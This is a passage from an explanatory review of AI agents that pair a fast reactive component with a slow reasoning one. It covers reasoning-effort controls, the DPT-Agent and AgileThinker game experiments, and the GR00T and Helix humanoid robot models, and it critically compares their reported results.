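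The model can be confident and wrong, so the method relies on the outcome of the whole attempt to distinguish confidence from correctness. A variant that also adjusted the credit in failed attempts, penalizing confident steps more heavily, pushed the model away from confident steps. It dropped to level 1 for 83% of its steps on the household tasks, and its success rate there fell from 92.5% to 83%.

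The tests used 200 household tasks and 200 tasks from ScienceWorld. CogRouter, starting from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 82.3% on average with 1,641 tokens per task. The most informative comparison is with GRPO, which started from the same model and reached 68.3% with 4,367 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 64%, but it had not been trained specifically on these tasks, whereas CogRouter had been trained on thousands of similar ones. A method with only two modes, thinking and not thinking, reached 63%, but its training encouraged the model to skip thinking at every step, so the result does not prove that four levels are better than two.

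CogRouter did most of its deep thinking early. In ScienceWorld, it used level 4 for 22% of opening steps and about 7% once the structure of the task was clear. Its use of level 1 rose from 49% of opening steps to 95% of final ones. It also used level 4 more on long tasks than on short ones. The model trained with GRPO used level 4 for more than half its steps throughout.

### Reasoning effort in commercial models

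The leading commercial models of late 2026 also vary how much they think, and their makers let developers adjust the amount. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of its developer documentation, explains that Claude assesses each request's complexity and decides whether to think before answering, and how much. Claude may answer a simple factual question immediately, but it reasons longer about a difficult programming error. Developers set an effort level (*low*, *medium*, *high*, *xhigh* or *max*), which makes thinking more or less likely but does not fix its length. When Claude uses tools over many steps, most of the reasoning typically comes at the start, and steps that only process a tool's output may have none, even at *max*. CogRouter's training produced much the same pattern.

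Developers have limited control over this adaptive thinking, which is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. They can instruct the model to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's own tests this did not stop it from thinking when the effort level was medium or higher. Lowering the effort level works better.

More effort does not always help. Anthropic's *Effort* recommends starting Fable 5.2 at *high*, its default, because that level already provides most of the improvement and further gains depend on the task. At *max*, the model is slower and more expensive, often for only a small gain. Anthropic advises developers to compare levels on their own tasks, and to do so again when they change models.

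Effort affects an agent's actions as well as its thinking. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming tool, at a higher level Claude reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before it returns to the user. At a lower level it is more likely to ask the user for missing context. A developer who lowers the setting to save money may therefore get an agent that interrupts more often.

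Other laboratories offer similar controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five effort levels, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a setting for the maximum depth of thinking in Google's models.

### What each design needs to know

SOFAI's gate is the most demanding because its formula needs to know how long the slow solver will take and how much reward each solver is likely to earn. SOFAI can estimate these on a grid that it crosses 500 times, with a simulator to replay old routes. An agent with an unfamiliar task has no such record. The planning version avoids most of this estimation because it can test a plan before using it, which comes close to Gat's ideal of detecting every failure. With a reliable test like this, a designer hardly needs an estimate of confidence.

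SwiftSage needs an environment that reports problems, and its "stuck" rule depends on a running score, which few real tasks have. CogniWeb instead counts repeated failures. This detects an agent that keeps clicking a broken button, but not one that moves through the wrong pages without errors. Both systems also need the slow component to be better than the fast one, but neither checks this.

CogRouter needs a success signal only during training. Afterwards it can choose a level without a score or an error message, but its choices reflect the tasks it was trained on, and Yang and colleagues tested it in the same two environments where they had trained it. Commercial models receive a far wider range of requests and have to identify a hard one before reasoning about it. If a model treats a hard question as easy, it skips the reasoning that might have exposed the error. The developer's effort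 setting shifts the overall balance between quick and slow solving but cannot correct that particular mistake.

The right choice also depends on how much harm an error would do. SOFAI has a setting for risk aversion, and SwiftSage sends decisive actions to Sage regardless of how well Swift is doing. In both cases a person has to tell the agent what is at stake. SOFAI's gate is the only one of these that explicitly includes time in its calculations, and it treats time as a limited resource. The goal and the penalties stay where they are while the slow solver runs.

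## How can an agent act while it is still thinking?

In some settings, an agent can't pause while its slow component works. A person in a conversation expects a reply within seconds, beef burns if nobody takes it off the pan, and a walking robot falls over if its legs stop receiving commands. Many designers therefore run the fast and slow components at once, so that the fast one can keep acting on the slow one's latest output. Gat's three-layer robots worked this way in the 1990s, and some chatbots, game-playing agents and humanoid robots do now.

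### Plans that are out of date on arrival

Suppose the slow component observes the world at time $t$ and takes time $L$ to produce a plan. The plan is ready at $t + L$, but it is based on the world as it was at $t$. If the component starts again immediately, the next plan arrives at $t + 2L$, and until then the agent has to use the first one. The information behind the current plan is therefore always between $L$ and $2L$ old.

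As with Gat's robots, this delay matters more when the surroundings change quickly. A designer can shorten $L$ by using a smaller model or less reasoning, though this usually lowers quality. The slow component can also supply something that stays valid for longer, such as a goal, a description of the user or a conditional rule, and leave fast-changing details to the fast component. Other designs change the timing. In AgileThinker, the fast component can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, and an agent for the video game Doom starts thinking when particular events occur.

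### Talker-Reasoner: replying from memory

Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024), in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*, divided a conversational agent into a Talker, which writes the replies, and a Reasoner, which makes plans, looks up information and keeps a record of what the agent believes about the user. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, connected the two mainly through a shared memory. The Talker produces each reply $u$ from

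$$u_{t+1} \sim \text{Talker}(u \mid o_{t+1}, b_{\text{mem}}, H_{\text{mem}})$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the user's latest message, $H_{\text{mem}}$ is the conversation so far, and $b_{\text{mem}}$ is the belief most recently stored in memory. That belief may not yet take account of the latest message. The Reasoner can go through many steps between two replies, including searches and intermediate conclusions, and it stores a new belief only at the end.

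An outdated belief often does little harm, because the Talker still has the user's latest words. If the user complains about a noisy street, the Talker can suggest earplugs before the Reasoner has recorded noise as the problem.

The researchers used this design to build a sleep coach, with advice from clinicians. The coach's belief is a structured record of the user's main concern, goals, habits, obstacles and bedroom. It also includes the current phase of the coaching: understanding the problem, setting goals or planning. Both components use the same language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the Reasoner is slow because it takes more steps. Under a fixed rule, the Talker replies at once in the first two phases, but in the planning phase it waits for the Reasoner to finish.

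One of the published conversations shows the rule failing. It goes as follows:

1. A user asks for help planning a relaxing bedtime environment. The stored phase is "understanding", so the Talker replies immediately and asks what disturbs the user's sleep.
2. The user mentions noise and light, and asks for a plan to deal with them. The stored belief has not changed, so the Talker again replies immediately, with a plan of its own that includes earplugs and blackout curtains.
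3. The user finds this useful but wants to go step by step and see some resources. By now the stored phase is "planning". The Talker waits, then copies out the Reasoner's answer, which recommends a calming colour scheme and links to videos about paint colours.

Christakopoulou and colleagues call the second reply a snap judgement. It happened because the waiting rule depends on the stored phase, which can be as out of date as the rest of the belief. The user asked for help with planning in the first message, but the Talker first waited for the Reasoner at its third reply. A rule that checked the latest message for requests for a plan would have made it wait sooner. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that the Talker should eventually judge from the user's query whether it needs the Reasoner.

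The slow answer wasn't obviously better, either. It provided the resources the user wanted, but its first step didn't address noise or light, which the Talker's quick plan had covered.

The evidence for the design consists of a few such dialogues. Christakopoulou and colleagues did not report how long replies took, how users rated the coach, or how a single model would have done in both roles. An agent that replies without waiting will reply sooner, but we can't tell from this work how much time that saves or how many answers get worse.

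### DPT-Agent: rewriting the rules during the game

A cooking game allows more exact measurement. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DPT-Agent to play a difficult version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make burgers to order. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, and a missed order or wrong dish loses 10. Beef left on the pan too long starts a fire. The game moves forward every quarter of a second whether or not the players act.

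DPT-Agent's fast component is a *finite-state machine*, a program with a fixed set of situations, an action for each, and rules for moving between situations. By default, it works on the order with the least time remaining. It chooses a task such as preparing lettuce, and a standard path-finding method turns the task into individual moves.

Meanwhile, an LLM receives three kinds of prompt:

- The *theory-of-mind* prompt asks for a description of the partner's habits and intentions, based on the game so far. Psychologists use this term for the ability to infer what other people believe or want.
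- The *reflection* prompt asks what has cost points or wasted time, and produces a short set of guidelines.
- The *code* prompt asks the LLM to turn the description and guidelines into tasks for the finite-state machine, some of which have conditions attached.

In one game, the LLM inferred within about 20 seconds that its partner was concentrating on beef. It recommended that DPT-Agent handle the lettuce and bread and assemble the burgers.

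The conditions help when the LLM is working from old information. A plain command to cook beef, based on the state of the kitchen half a minute ago, might produce a piece that is no longer needed. DPT-Agent's LLM can instead write a rule to cook beef only if fewer than three pieces are cooked or cooking. The machine checks this condition against the current state of the kitchen, so the rule can still be right even if the LLM based it on an old observation.

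Conditions can't make up for every delay. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, took an average of 36 seconds, or 144 game steps, to return new code. The games with human partners lasted 500 steps, just over two minutes, so an LLM answering one request after another could revise the rules only about three times per game. Zhang and colleagues classify the code prompt as part of System 1, even though it is one of the parts that take this long.

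#### The finite-state machine on its own

In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues had 28 LLMs each play 20 games of a single-player version, choosing every action themselves. All scored below the finite-state machine, which got 65 points without any LLM. GPT-4o came closest with 46, and only five models scored above zero. Many small models answered within a second or two but finished at −40, the score for missing four orders and serving nothing. All six reasoning models finished below zero. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-70b, took 6.7 seconds to choose each action, so its cook was active for only 45% of the game, compared with 90% for the finite-state machine.

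Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that real-time tasks need both fast and slow thinking. But it is equally consistent with this game suiting a good hand-written program.

They then tested DPT-Agent in the same single-player game, without the theory-of-mind prompt because there was no partner. The table compares its scores with those from the pilot for six of the models. Each score is the average of the middle half of the 20 games.

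| Model | LLM chooses every action | LLM directs the finite-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32b | −13.0 | 39.5 |
| o3-mini | −20.5 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | −42.5 | 60.0 |

The reasoning models did much better, because the cook kept working while they thought. The quick models in the table did worse than when they had chosen the actions themselves. None of the 15 models tested beat the 65 points that the finite-state machine scored alone. DeepSeek-R1-70b came close at 60, but many of the others fell far short. If DPT-Agent starts from the same rules as the machine tested alone, which the paper implies but does not state, this comparison isolates the slow component and shows that the LLM's instructions made the program worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slow responses make it hard to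 outperform the machine consistently, and that models often write faulty code.

A single-player game may be an unfair test of an LLM that is meant to adapt to a partner, because the default rules already cover most of what one cook has to do but contain nothing about a particular partner's habits.

#### Playing with a partner

The next trials used scripted partners that each did one job: preparing beef, preparing lettuce or assembling burgers. Across 17 models, DPT-Agent averaged 46.6 points. ReAct and Reflexion, two of the methods that Lin and colleagues had compared with SwiftSage, averaged 11.8 and 15.5. The finite-state machine probably explains more of this gap than the LLM's reasoning does, since the other two methods apparently had no default rules to fall back on. With o3-mini at high effort, ReAct and Reflexion contributed nothing to the orders and scored below −40, while DPT-Agent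 scored 55.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, gives a better idea of how much inferring the partner's intentions helps. Without the theory-of-mind prompt, DPT-Agent averaged 44.2, only 2.4 points less than with it. The prompt raised the score for ten models and lowered it for six. The seventeenth, QwQ-32b, can't be counted because its published scores are a copy of its response times. The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 gained almost 18 points from the prompt, while o3-mini at high effort lost nearly 11.

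In the trials with people, Zhang and colleagues gave every agent a finite-state machine and the same quick LLM, GPT-4o-mini, which makes the comparison much fairer. They recruited 71 students and kept data from 68. Each student played two games with each of four agents, on one of two kitchen layouts, without being told how the agents differed.

| Agent | Score, layout 1 | Score, layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
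| ReAct with finite-state machine | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion with finite-state machine | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

On the second layout, both versions of DPT-Agent beat the two rivals by more than 30 points, well beyond the uncertainty in the averages, so the way the slow component works can matter a good deal. The theory-of-mind prompt added about eight points on each layout. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the standard errors of the scores are between five and eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. On the first layout, the students ranked the full DPT-Agent highest, both as a collaborator and as the partner they preferred. On the second, they preferred the version without theory of mind, and that version did slightly more of the work.

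None of these trials included a finite-state machine playing with a partner but without an LLM. They show that one slow component can be better than another, but not whether an agent does better with a slow component at all. The single-player result makes this a serious omission, and it would have been easy to fix.

### Robots with a slow eye and a fast hand

A humanoid robot needs new motor commands many times a second. Its slow component is usually a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images as well as text and can connect an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup" to what the camera shows. Training on huge amounts of internet data helps these models recognise unfamiliar objects, but they are too large to run fast enough to control the robot's fingers directly, so a smaller network, often called a motor policy, produces the motor commands.

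#### GR00T N1

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes an open model of this kind. Ten times a second, a vision-language model processes the camera image and the instruction. It passes on sets of numbers, called features, that represent the image and the instruction, rather than a written plan. NVIDIA took these features from a middle layer of the vision-language model because this was faster than running the whole model and led to more successful movements.

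The motor policy turns the features into actions, at a rate of 120 per second. It produces them in batches of 16 by starting from random numbers $A^0$ and refining them in $K = 4$ steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{K} V(\phi, A^{\tau}, q)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the features from the vision-language model, $q$ for the current state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles, and $V$ for the network's estimate of how to change the numbers to get closer to a sensible movement.

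The formula also shows that old information enters through $\phi$. The motor policy has no camera input, so $\phi$ contains all its information about the surroundings. If somebody moves a cup, the policy cannot respond until the vision-language model has processed a new image. At ten images a second the delay is short, but the "fast" part still responds quickly only to changes in the robot's own body.

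NVIDIA trained the two parts together, so that errors in the movements could also be used to adjust how the model processes images, but left its language component unchanged. The company had only 88 hours of its own recordings of people remotely controlling the robot. It added 827 hours of generated video, simulated movements equivalent to 6,500 hours, data from other robots, and videos of people at work.

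On a real humanoid, GR00T N1 had an average success rate of 76.8% on tasks such as putting objects into containers, closing drawers and handing a part to another robot. Diffusion Policy, an established method that learned from the same demonstrations but without the earlier training, reached 46.4%. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 reached 42.6% and Diffusion Policy 10.2%. These differences are large, though most tasks had only ten trials and the scores include partial credit. They mainly reflect GR00T N1's extra training data. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* paper reports no comparison with an undivided model trained on the same data, so it does not show whether dividing the model into two parts helped.

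#### Helix

*Helix*, a February 2025 report by the robot company Figure on its own model, deals with the delay more directly. The vision-language model runs seven to nine times a second and condenses the image, the robot's state and the instruction into a single vector, a list of numbers that represents what the robot should be doing. It writes the vector to shared memory, where the motor policy reads it. The motor policy sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second, so it uses each vector for 22 to 29 commands.

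Helix's motor policy also receives the camera images, so the vector can stay the same while the policy follows a moving object. In Figure's example, two robots put groceries away together, and the policy adjusts to the other robot's movements while the goal of handing over a bag of cookies doesn't change.

Figure also trained the motor policy to handle the delay. If both parts had always received images from the same moment during training, the policy would have learned to rely on an up-to-date vector, which it never has on a real robot. Figure therefore offset the two inputs by the delay it expected in use, so the policy learned to combine a new image with a slightly old vector. This should work well when the delay is short and regular, as it is on a robot with a separate processor for each part. It is harder to see how it would help DPT-Agent, whose delays range from two seconds to more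 than half a minute depending on the LLM.

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations, adjusting both parts at once by passing errors back from the motor policy through the vector. Figure reported that its robots could pick up thousands of small household objects they had not seen before. It published videos but no success rates, so readers cannot compare Helix with GR00T N1 or with a version of Helix without the slow part.

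#### The 2026 successors

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes a version of the model that controls the whole body and adds a third part below the other two. This "System 0" has only 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. The motor policy now sends System 0 target positions for every joint instead of controlling the motors directly. Figure trained System 0 in simulation, using over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and it replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

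| | Vision-language model | Motor policy | Passed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | 10 times a second | 120 actions a second | Features of the image and instruction |
| Helix | 7–9 times a second | 200 commands a second | One vector |
| Helix 02 | Rate not published | 200 commands a second, carried out by a balance controller at 1,000 | A series of vectors, one goal after another |

The slow part of Helix 02 can set goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, without planning any footsteps. In a four-minute video, a robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it, taking 61 actions without human help. This sequence is far longer than GR00T N1's tabletop tasks, but the video is a demonstration, and Figure did not report how often the robot completes the whole sequence.

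The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) that Figure took robots running Helix 2.5, its September 2026 model, to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds without any training in those homes. Pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour raised the success rate from under 10% to 56%. Figure kept the architecture the same in this comparison, so the improvement is evidence that the training data helped, not that any particular division into fast and slow parts did.

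NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). According to the journalist 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, the model predicts the robot's next actions and the next camera images together. When it inserts a part into a slot, for example, it predicts both how the arm should move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Because it learns from changes in images, it can be trained on ordinary videos of people, and NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of them.

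A separate reasoning model now plans and checks the results, while GR00T 2 carries out the actions and recovers from mishaps. The slow part of GR00T N1 interpreted each image within a tenth of a second, whereas the reasoning model works on longer stretches of a task, which is closer to what Gat's deliberator did. NVIDIA's robots assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each. These success rates do not separate the planner's contribution from GR00T 2's.

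General-purpose models are now good enough to control robots themselves, which raises the question of whether a robot still needs a specialised fast part. According to 易, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robotics benchmark RoboLab-120, but took 18.56 seconds each time it ran. The fastest version of GR00T 2 predicts actions in about 124 milliseconds, roughly 150 times faster. A robot that relied on Astra alone, and ran it continuously, would be acting on information between 19 and 37 seconds old. It could still choose which toy part to pick up next, but it would be far too late to correct a slipping grip.

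## What does planning add to a purely reactive agent?

To measure what planning adds, researchers need to give a reactive agent and a planning agent the same task, and vary the task's difficulty and the time the agents have. The trials of DPT-Agent with a partner did not do this. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, ran a much fuller comparison and found that planning adds a lot when a task is hard and there is some time to think. On easy tasks it adds almost nothing, and when time is very short it can lower the score.

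### Three games with a token clock

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep moving while a language model thinks:

- In *Freeway*, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. Harder versions need more steps to cross.
- In *Snake*, the player steers a snake towards food that disappears after a while. The snake grows as it eats, and dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. Harder versions have more obstacles.
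- In *Overcooked*, the player makes onion soup with a scripted partner, who delivers onions sometimes to a pot and sometimes to a counter. Harder versions have a longer counter to walk around.

A game lasts at most 100 steps. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game.

The clock counts tokens instead of seconds. A language model generates tokens at a nearly constant rate, so the token count is a good measure of time that does not depend on the hardware. The game advances one step for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens the agent could have generated. If the agent has no move ready, the cook stands still, and the snake and the pedestrian keep going in the same direction.

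The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, an LLM without special training in long reasoning, to choose one move per step based on the current state. The planning agent uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It thinks for as many steps as it needs, returns a sequence of moves, plays them, and then starts again.

The third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models as parallel threads. R1 plans continuously. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the current state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the move. V3's prompt describes R1's text as a reference that may be out of date, not as an order. Most two-part agents have to wait for a finished plan, but in AgileThinker a conclusion that R1 reaches halfway through its reasoning can affect the next move.

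### What the agents scored

Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times in every setting, four times from each of eight starting positions. The table shows averages over the three games.

| Difficulty | Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
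| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent scores the same at every speed because V3 can answer within the shortest step, but its score drops sharply as the games get harder. The planning agent is the best of the three with 32,000 tokens per step but nearly useless with 4,000.

A game of Snake shows how the reactive and planning agents each fail. At the third step, the reactive agent headed for the nearest food, which led it into a trap, and it crashed three steps later. R1's reasoning had identified this danger and found that the food would last long enough to eat later. But the planning agent was still analysing the position from the first step while the snake kept moving by default, and it then followed an outdated plan into a wall. In AgileThinker, V3 combined the warning in R1's unfinished reasoning with the snake's current position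 and turned up towards a safer piece of food.

### Where the gain disappears

On easy games, the reactive agent does as well as AgileThinker, and slightly better in Freeway and Snake. With ample time, the planning agent also catches up with AgileThinker, and in Snake at 32,000 tokens per step it scored 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83. R1 had time to finish its plans, so letting a weaker model choose each move probably hurt AgileThinker.

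AgileThinker's lead over the reactive agent also shrinks with less time per step, from about 0.5 at 32,000 tokens to 0.19 at 4,000. In Snake the reactive agent ends up ahead, 0.48 to 0.42. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which can play both roles because its thinking can be switched on or off. At 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent was ahead in two of the three games and averaged 0.42, against 0.39 for AgileThinker. At 16,000, AgileThinker scored 0.74 and neither of the other agents passed 0.44.

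The combination therefore helps most in a middle range, where quick answers are often wrong and the planner has time to work out something useful but not to finish. Wen and colleagues emphasise that AgileThinker's advantage grows with time pressure. Its advantage over the planner does grow, but its advantage over the reactive agent shrinks.

### Shorter reasoning and written programs

A simpler design uses a reasoning model alone and cuts it off when time runs out. Wen and colleagues tried this with R1 on medium games. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.01, far below V3's 0.39, because it was usually cut off before it had chosen a move. With 8,000 tokens, its average rose to 0.29, and in Overcooked it beat V3 by 0.66 to 0.37. So truncation does little harm if the reasoning nearly fits in the time available, but a model trained to answer quickly does much better than a reasoning model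 stopped halfway.

In another setup, R1 wrote a program to choose the moves. This worked well in Freeway, where a short program can search every possible sequence of moves. At hard difficulty, the programs scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for AgileThinker. Snake has no such simple solution, and the programs averaged 0.18 at medium difficulty. One of them looked only five moves ahead. In Overcooked, one program considered little beyond what the cook was holding, so the cook stood idle with an onion when every pot was full.

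### Dividing the time, and testing with a real clock

AgileThinker's designer must decide how much of each step to reserve for V3. If V3 has too little time, it cannot use R1's reasoning. If it has too much, it starts early, receives less of that reasoning, and sits idle after choosing its move. In steps of 8,000 tokens, the best share was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. These amounts were close to the most V3 would use without a limit, which a designer can measure beforehand. A rough estimate is enough, because AgileThinker beat both single agents over a wide range of settings.

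Wen and colleagues then measured time in minutes instead of tokens and gave each step six minutes, about the time DeepSeek's service needed for 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. The reactive agent scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 in the same games, and the planning agent scored no more than 0.12 in any of them.

This confirms that tokens are a fair substitute for seconds, but the snake moved only once every six minutes, while DPT-Agent's kitchen changed four times a second. Wen and colleagues measured how planning depends on the ratio between the speed of the model and the speed of the world. Their results would apply to a faster game only if the models became faster by the same factor.

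### Structure or extra computation?

AgileThinker runs two models at once, so it can generate more tokens than either of the other agents. Its gain might come from this extra computation rather than from the split between a fast and a slow thread. To test this, Wen and colleagues made the threads take turns, so that together they could generate no more tokens per step than a single agent.

| Game | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker, taking turns | AgileThinker, in parallel |
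|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Snake | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Overcooked | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain remained when the agents had the same token limit. Wen and colleagues concluded that it comes mainly from "cognitive specialization" and not from computing resources. The comparison with the planning agent supports this well, since that agent could think without pause and still did badly. The comparison with the reactive agent is weaker evidence because V3 stops as soon as it has an answer, typically long before 8,000 tokens, so the shared limit did not equalise how many tokens the agents actually generated.

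A stricter test would let the reactive agent use its spare tokens, for example by proposing a move several times and taking the most common one. This kind of baseline can change the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of systems in which several model calls exchange messages. In 123 comparisons the system beat a single answer from one model, but 53 of these gains vanished when the single model could combine several answers. The proportion may not carry over to a game-playing agent, which differs a lot from these systems, but AgileThinker has not been tested against this kind of baseline.

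AgileThinker may benefit more from access to unfinished reasoning than from simply having a second model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't expose its reasoning, so Wen and colleagues could test only a reduced version in which the reactive thread reads finished plans. In medium Freeway at 8,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.31, barely more than the 0.25 of Gemini's planning agent. With DeepSeek, the full version scored 0.85 and the planning agent 0.23. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. Testing the reduced version on DeepSeek, with R1's unfinished text hidden from V3, would be much more informative.

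Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, studied the same problem in small language models. They attached a second network to a base model and let the two exchange lists of numbers instead of text. As a control, they gave a single model the same number of extra slots for intermediate computation. With GPT-2 as the base, the pair averaged 48.5% on five benchmarks and the single model 48.1%, even though the pair had about twice as many trainable parameters. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that current dual designs mostly add computation. With a second base model, Qwen-3, the pair led by 8.7 percentage points, which fits this explanation less well. However, that lead is hard to interpret because further training alone had lowered Qwen-3's scores.

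### One model that learns to hurry

A single model can also learn to manage its own time. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. The games kept running while the model reasoned, and new observations entered its context as they did. During training, the time between game updates shrank from 1,600 tokens to the target. At test time, the games updated every 50 to 400 tokens, far more often than in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

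Schneider and colleagues trained the same model to output moves without reasoning, as a reactive baseline. This is the cleanest comparison available because there is only one network and no second thread. The reasoning version outperformed the reactive one by an average of 33% on the kinds of task used in training, and matched or beat it even at the highest speed.

They also analysed how games ended in an unfamiliar version of Frogger, with an update every 50 tokens:

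| Training | Acted too late | Made a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that wait | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a forced move at every update | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 19% | 12% | 69% |

The first model reasons well but never finishes in time, like Wen and colleagues' planning agent. The second always finishes in time but reasons badly, like their reactive agent. Both models use the same network and differ only in how they were trained.

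AgileThinker, built from the model trained in games that pause until the model acts, earned an average of 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks, no more than that model earned without a second thread. Schneider and colleagues' own method earned 83%, but their model had practised under time pressure and AgileThinker's had not. The gap therefore shows the value of that practice and is little evidence against using two threads. Nobody has yet trained both threads of AgileThinker under time pressure and compared the result with a single model.

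### Frontier models in fast games

Much stronger models still have the same difficulty. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested current models on 100 short visual games. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could run each game at normal speed, slow it down, or pause it while the model thought. They gave GPT-6 Astra two levels of reasoning effort:

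| Game speed | Low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

The pattern resembles Wen and colleagues' results, although low reasoning effort is not the same as no planning. Extra reasoning added 17 percentage points when the game paused for the agent and one point when it did not. A person who tried 20 of the games at normal speed passed nine.

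When Astra could write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose to 31%, because it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by its appearance and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra had in effect built its own fast component for the task. R1's programs had succeeded only where a simple search was enough, so stronger programming ability makes this approach useful for more tasks. This approach still depends on whether a script can pick out the relevant details from the screen.

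### Removing the planner from a navigation agent

Planning can help even when a fast component is already good at its job and the world waits. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Run, Ruminate, and Regulate*, built an agent that moves through photographed buildings to find an object, following instructions such as "Bring me the towel". The fast component, the Runner, is a navigation model with about 160 million parameters. The slow one, the Ruminator, prompts GPT-4o to describe the surroundings, make a plan and choose a direction. A gate called the Regulator starts the Ruminator under any of three conditions:

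- *Looping*: the agent has returned to one place more than four times, or its route has become longer than 20 steps.
- *Scoring*: a small network trained on earlier routes estimates that this one is likely to fail.
- *Ending*: the Runner wants to stop, but GPT-4o judges that it has not reached the destination.

The Ruminator then stays in control until the end of the task and can send the agent back to the start if the route has gone badly wrong.

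Zhong and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time on REVERIE, a benchmark with short and rather vague instructions. The efficiency score in the table gives less credit for a success if the route was longer than necessary.

| Version | Success rate | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.8% | 42.1 |
| Runner alone | 51.4% | 36.5 |
| Weaker LLM (MiniGPT-4) as Ruminator | 49.4% | 35.7 |
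| Without the looping rule | 53.4% | 41.4 |
| Without the scoring rule | 51.7% | 39.4 |
| Without the ending rule | 53.5% | 40.5 |

Planning raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, though it improved efficiency more. The Runner was already strong, whereas MapGPT, an earlier agent that has an LLM choose every step, succeeded 31.6% of the time on the same benchmark. An LLM that navigates worse than the Runner overall can still help on the routes where the Runner gets lost, but only if it is good enough. With MiniGPT-4, the agent did worse than with no slow component.

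The gain in success also depended heavily on the gate. Without the scoring rule, the agent succeeded barely more often than the Runner alone, even though it still had GPT-4o and the other two rules.

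## When should the fast component hand a decision to the slow one?

Tests of Zhong and colleagues' navigation agent suggest that an agent needs a good planner and must also call it at the right moments. A principle from 1991 defines when thinking is worthwhile, but applying it requires quantities an agent seldom has. Most gates use a substitute, such as the fast component's confidence in its answer, and some substitutes work much better than others.

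### The value of a computation

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should carry out a computation only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the principle in terms of beliefs. Suppose the agent has beliefs $b$, and a computation $c$ would change them to some new beliefs $b'$. Let $U(a \mid b)$ be the value the agent expects from action $a$, given beliefs $b$. The computation is worth doing if

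$$\mathbb{E}_{b' \mid c}\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) > \text{cost}(c)$$

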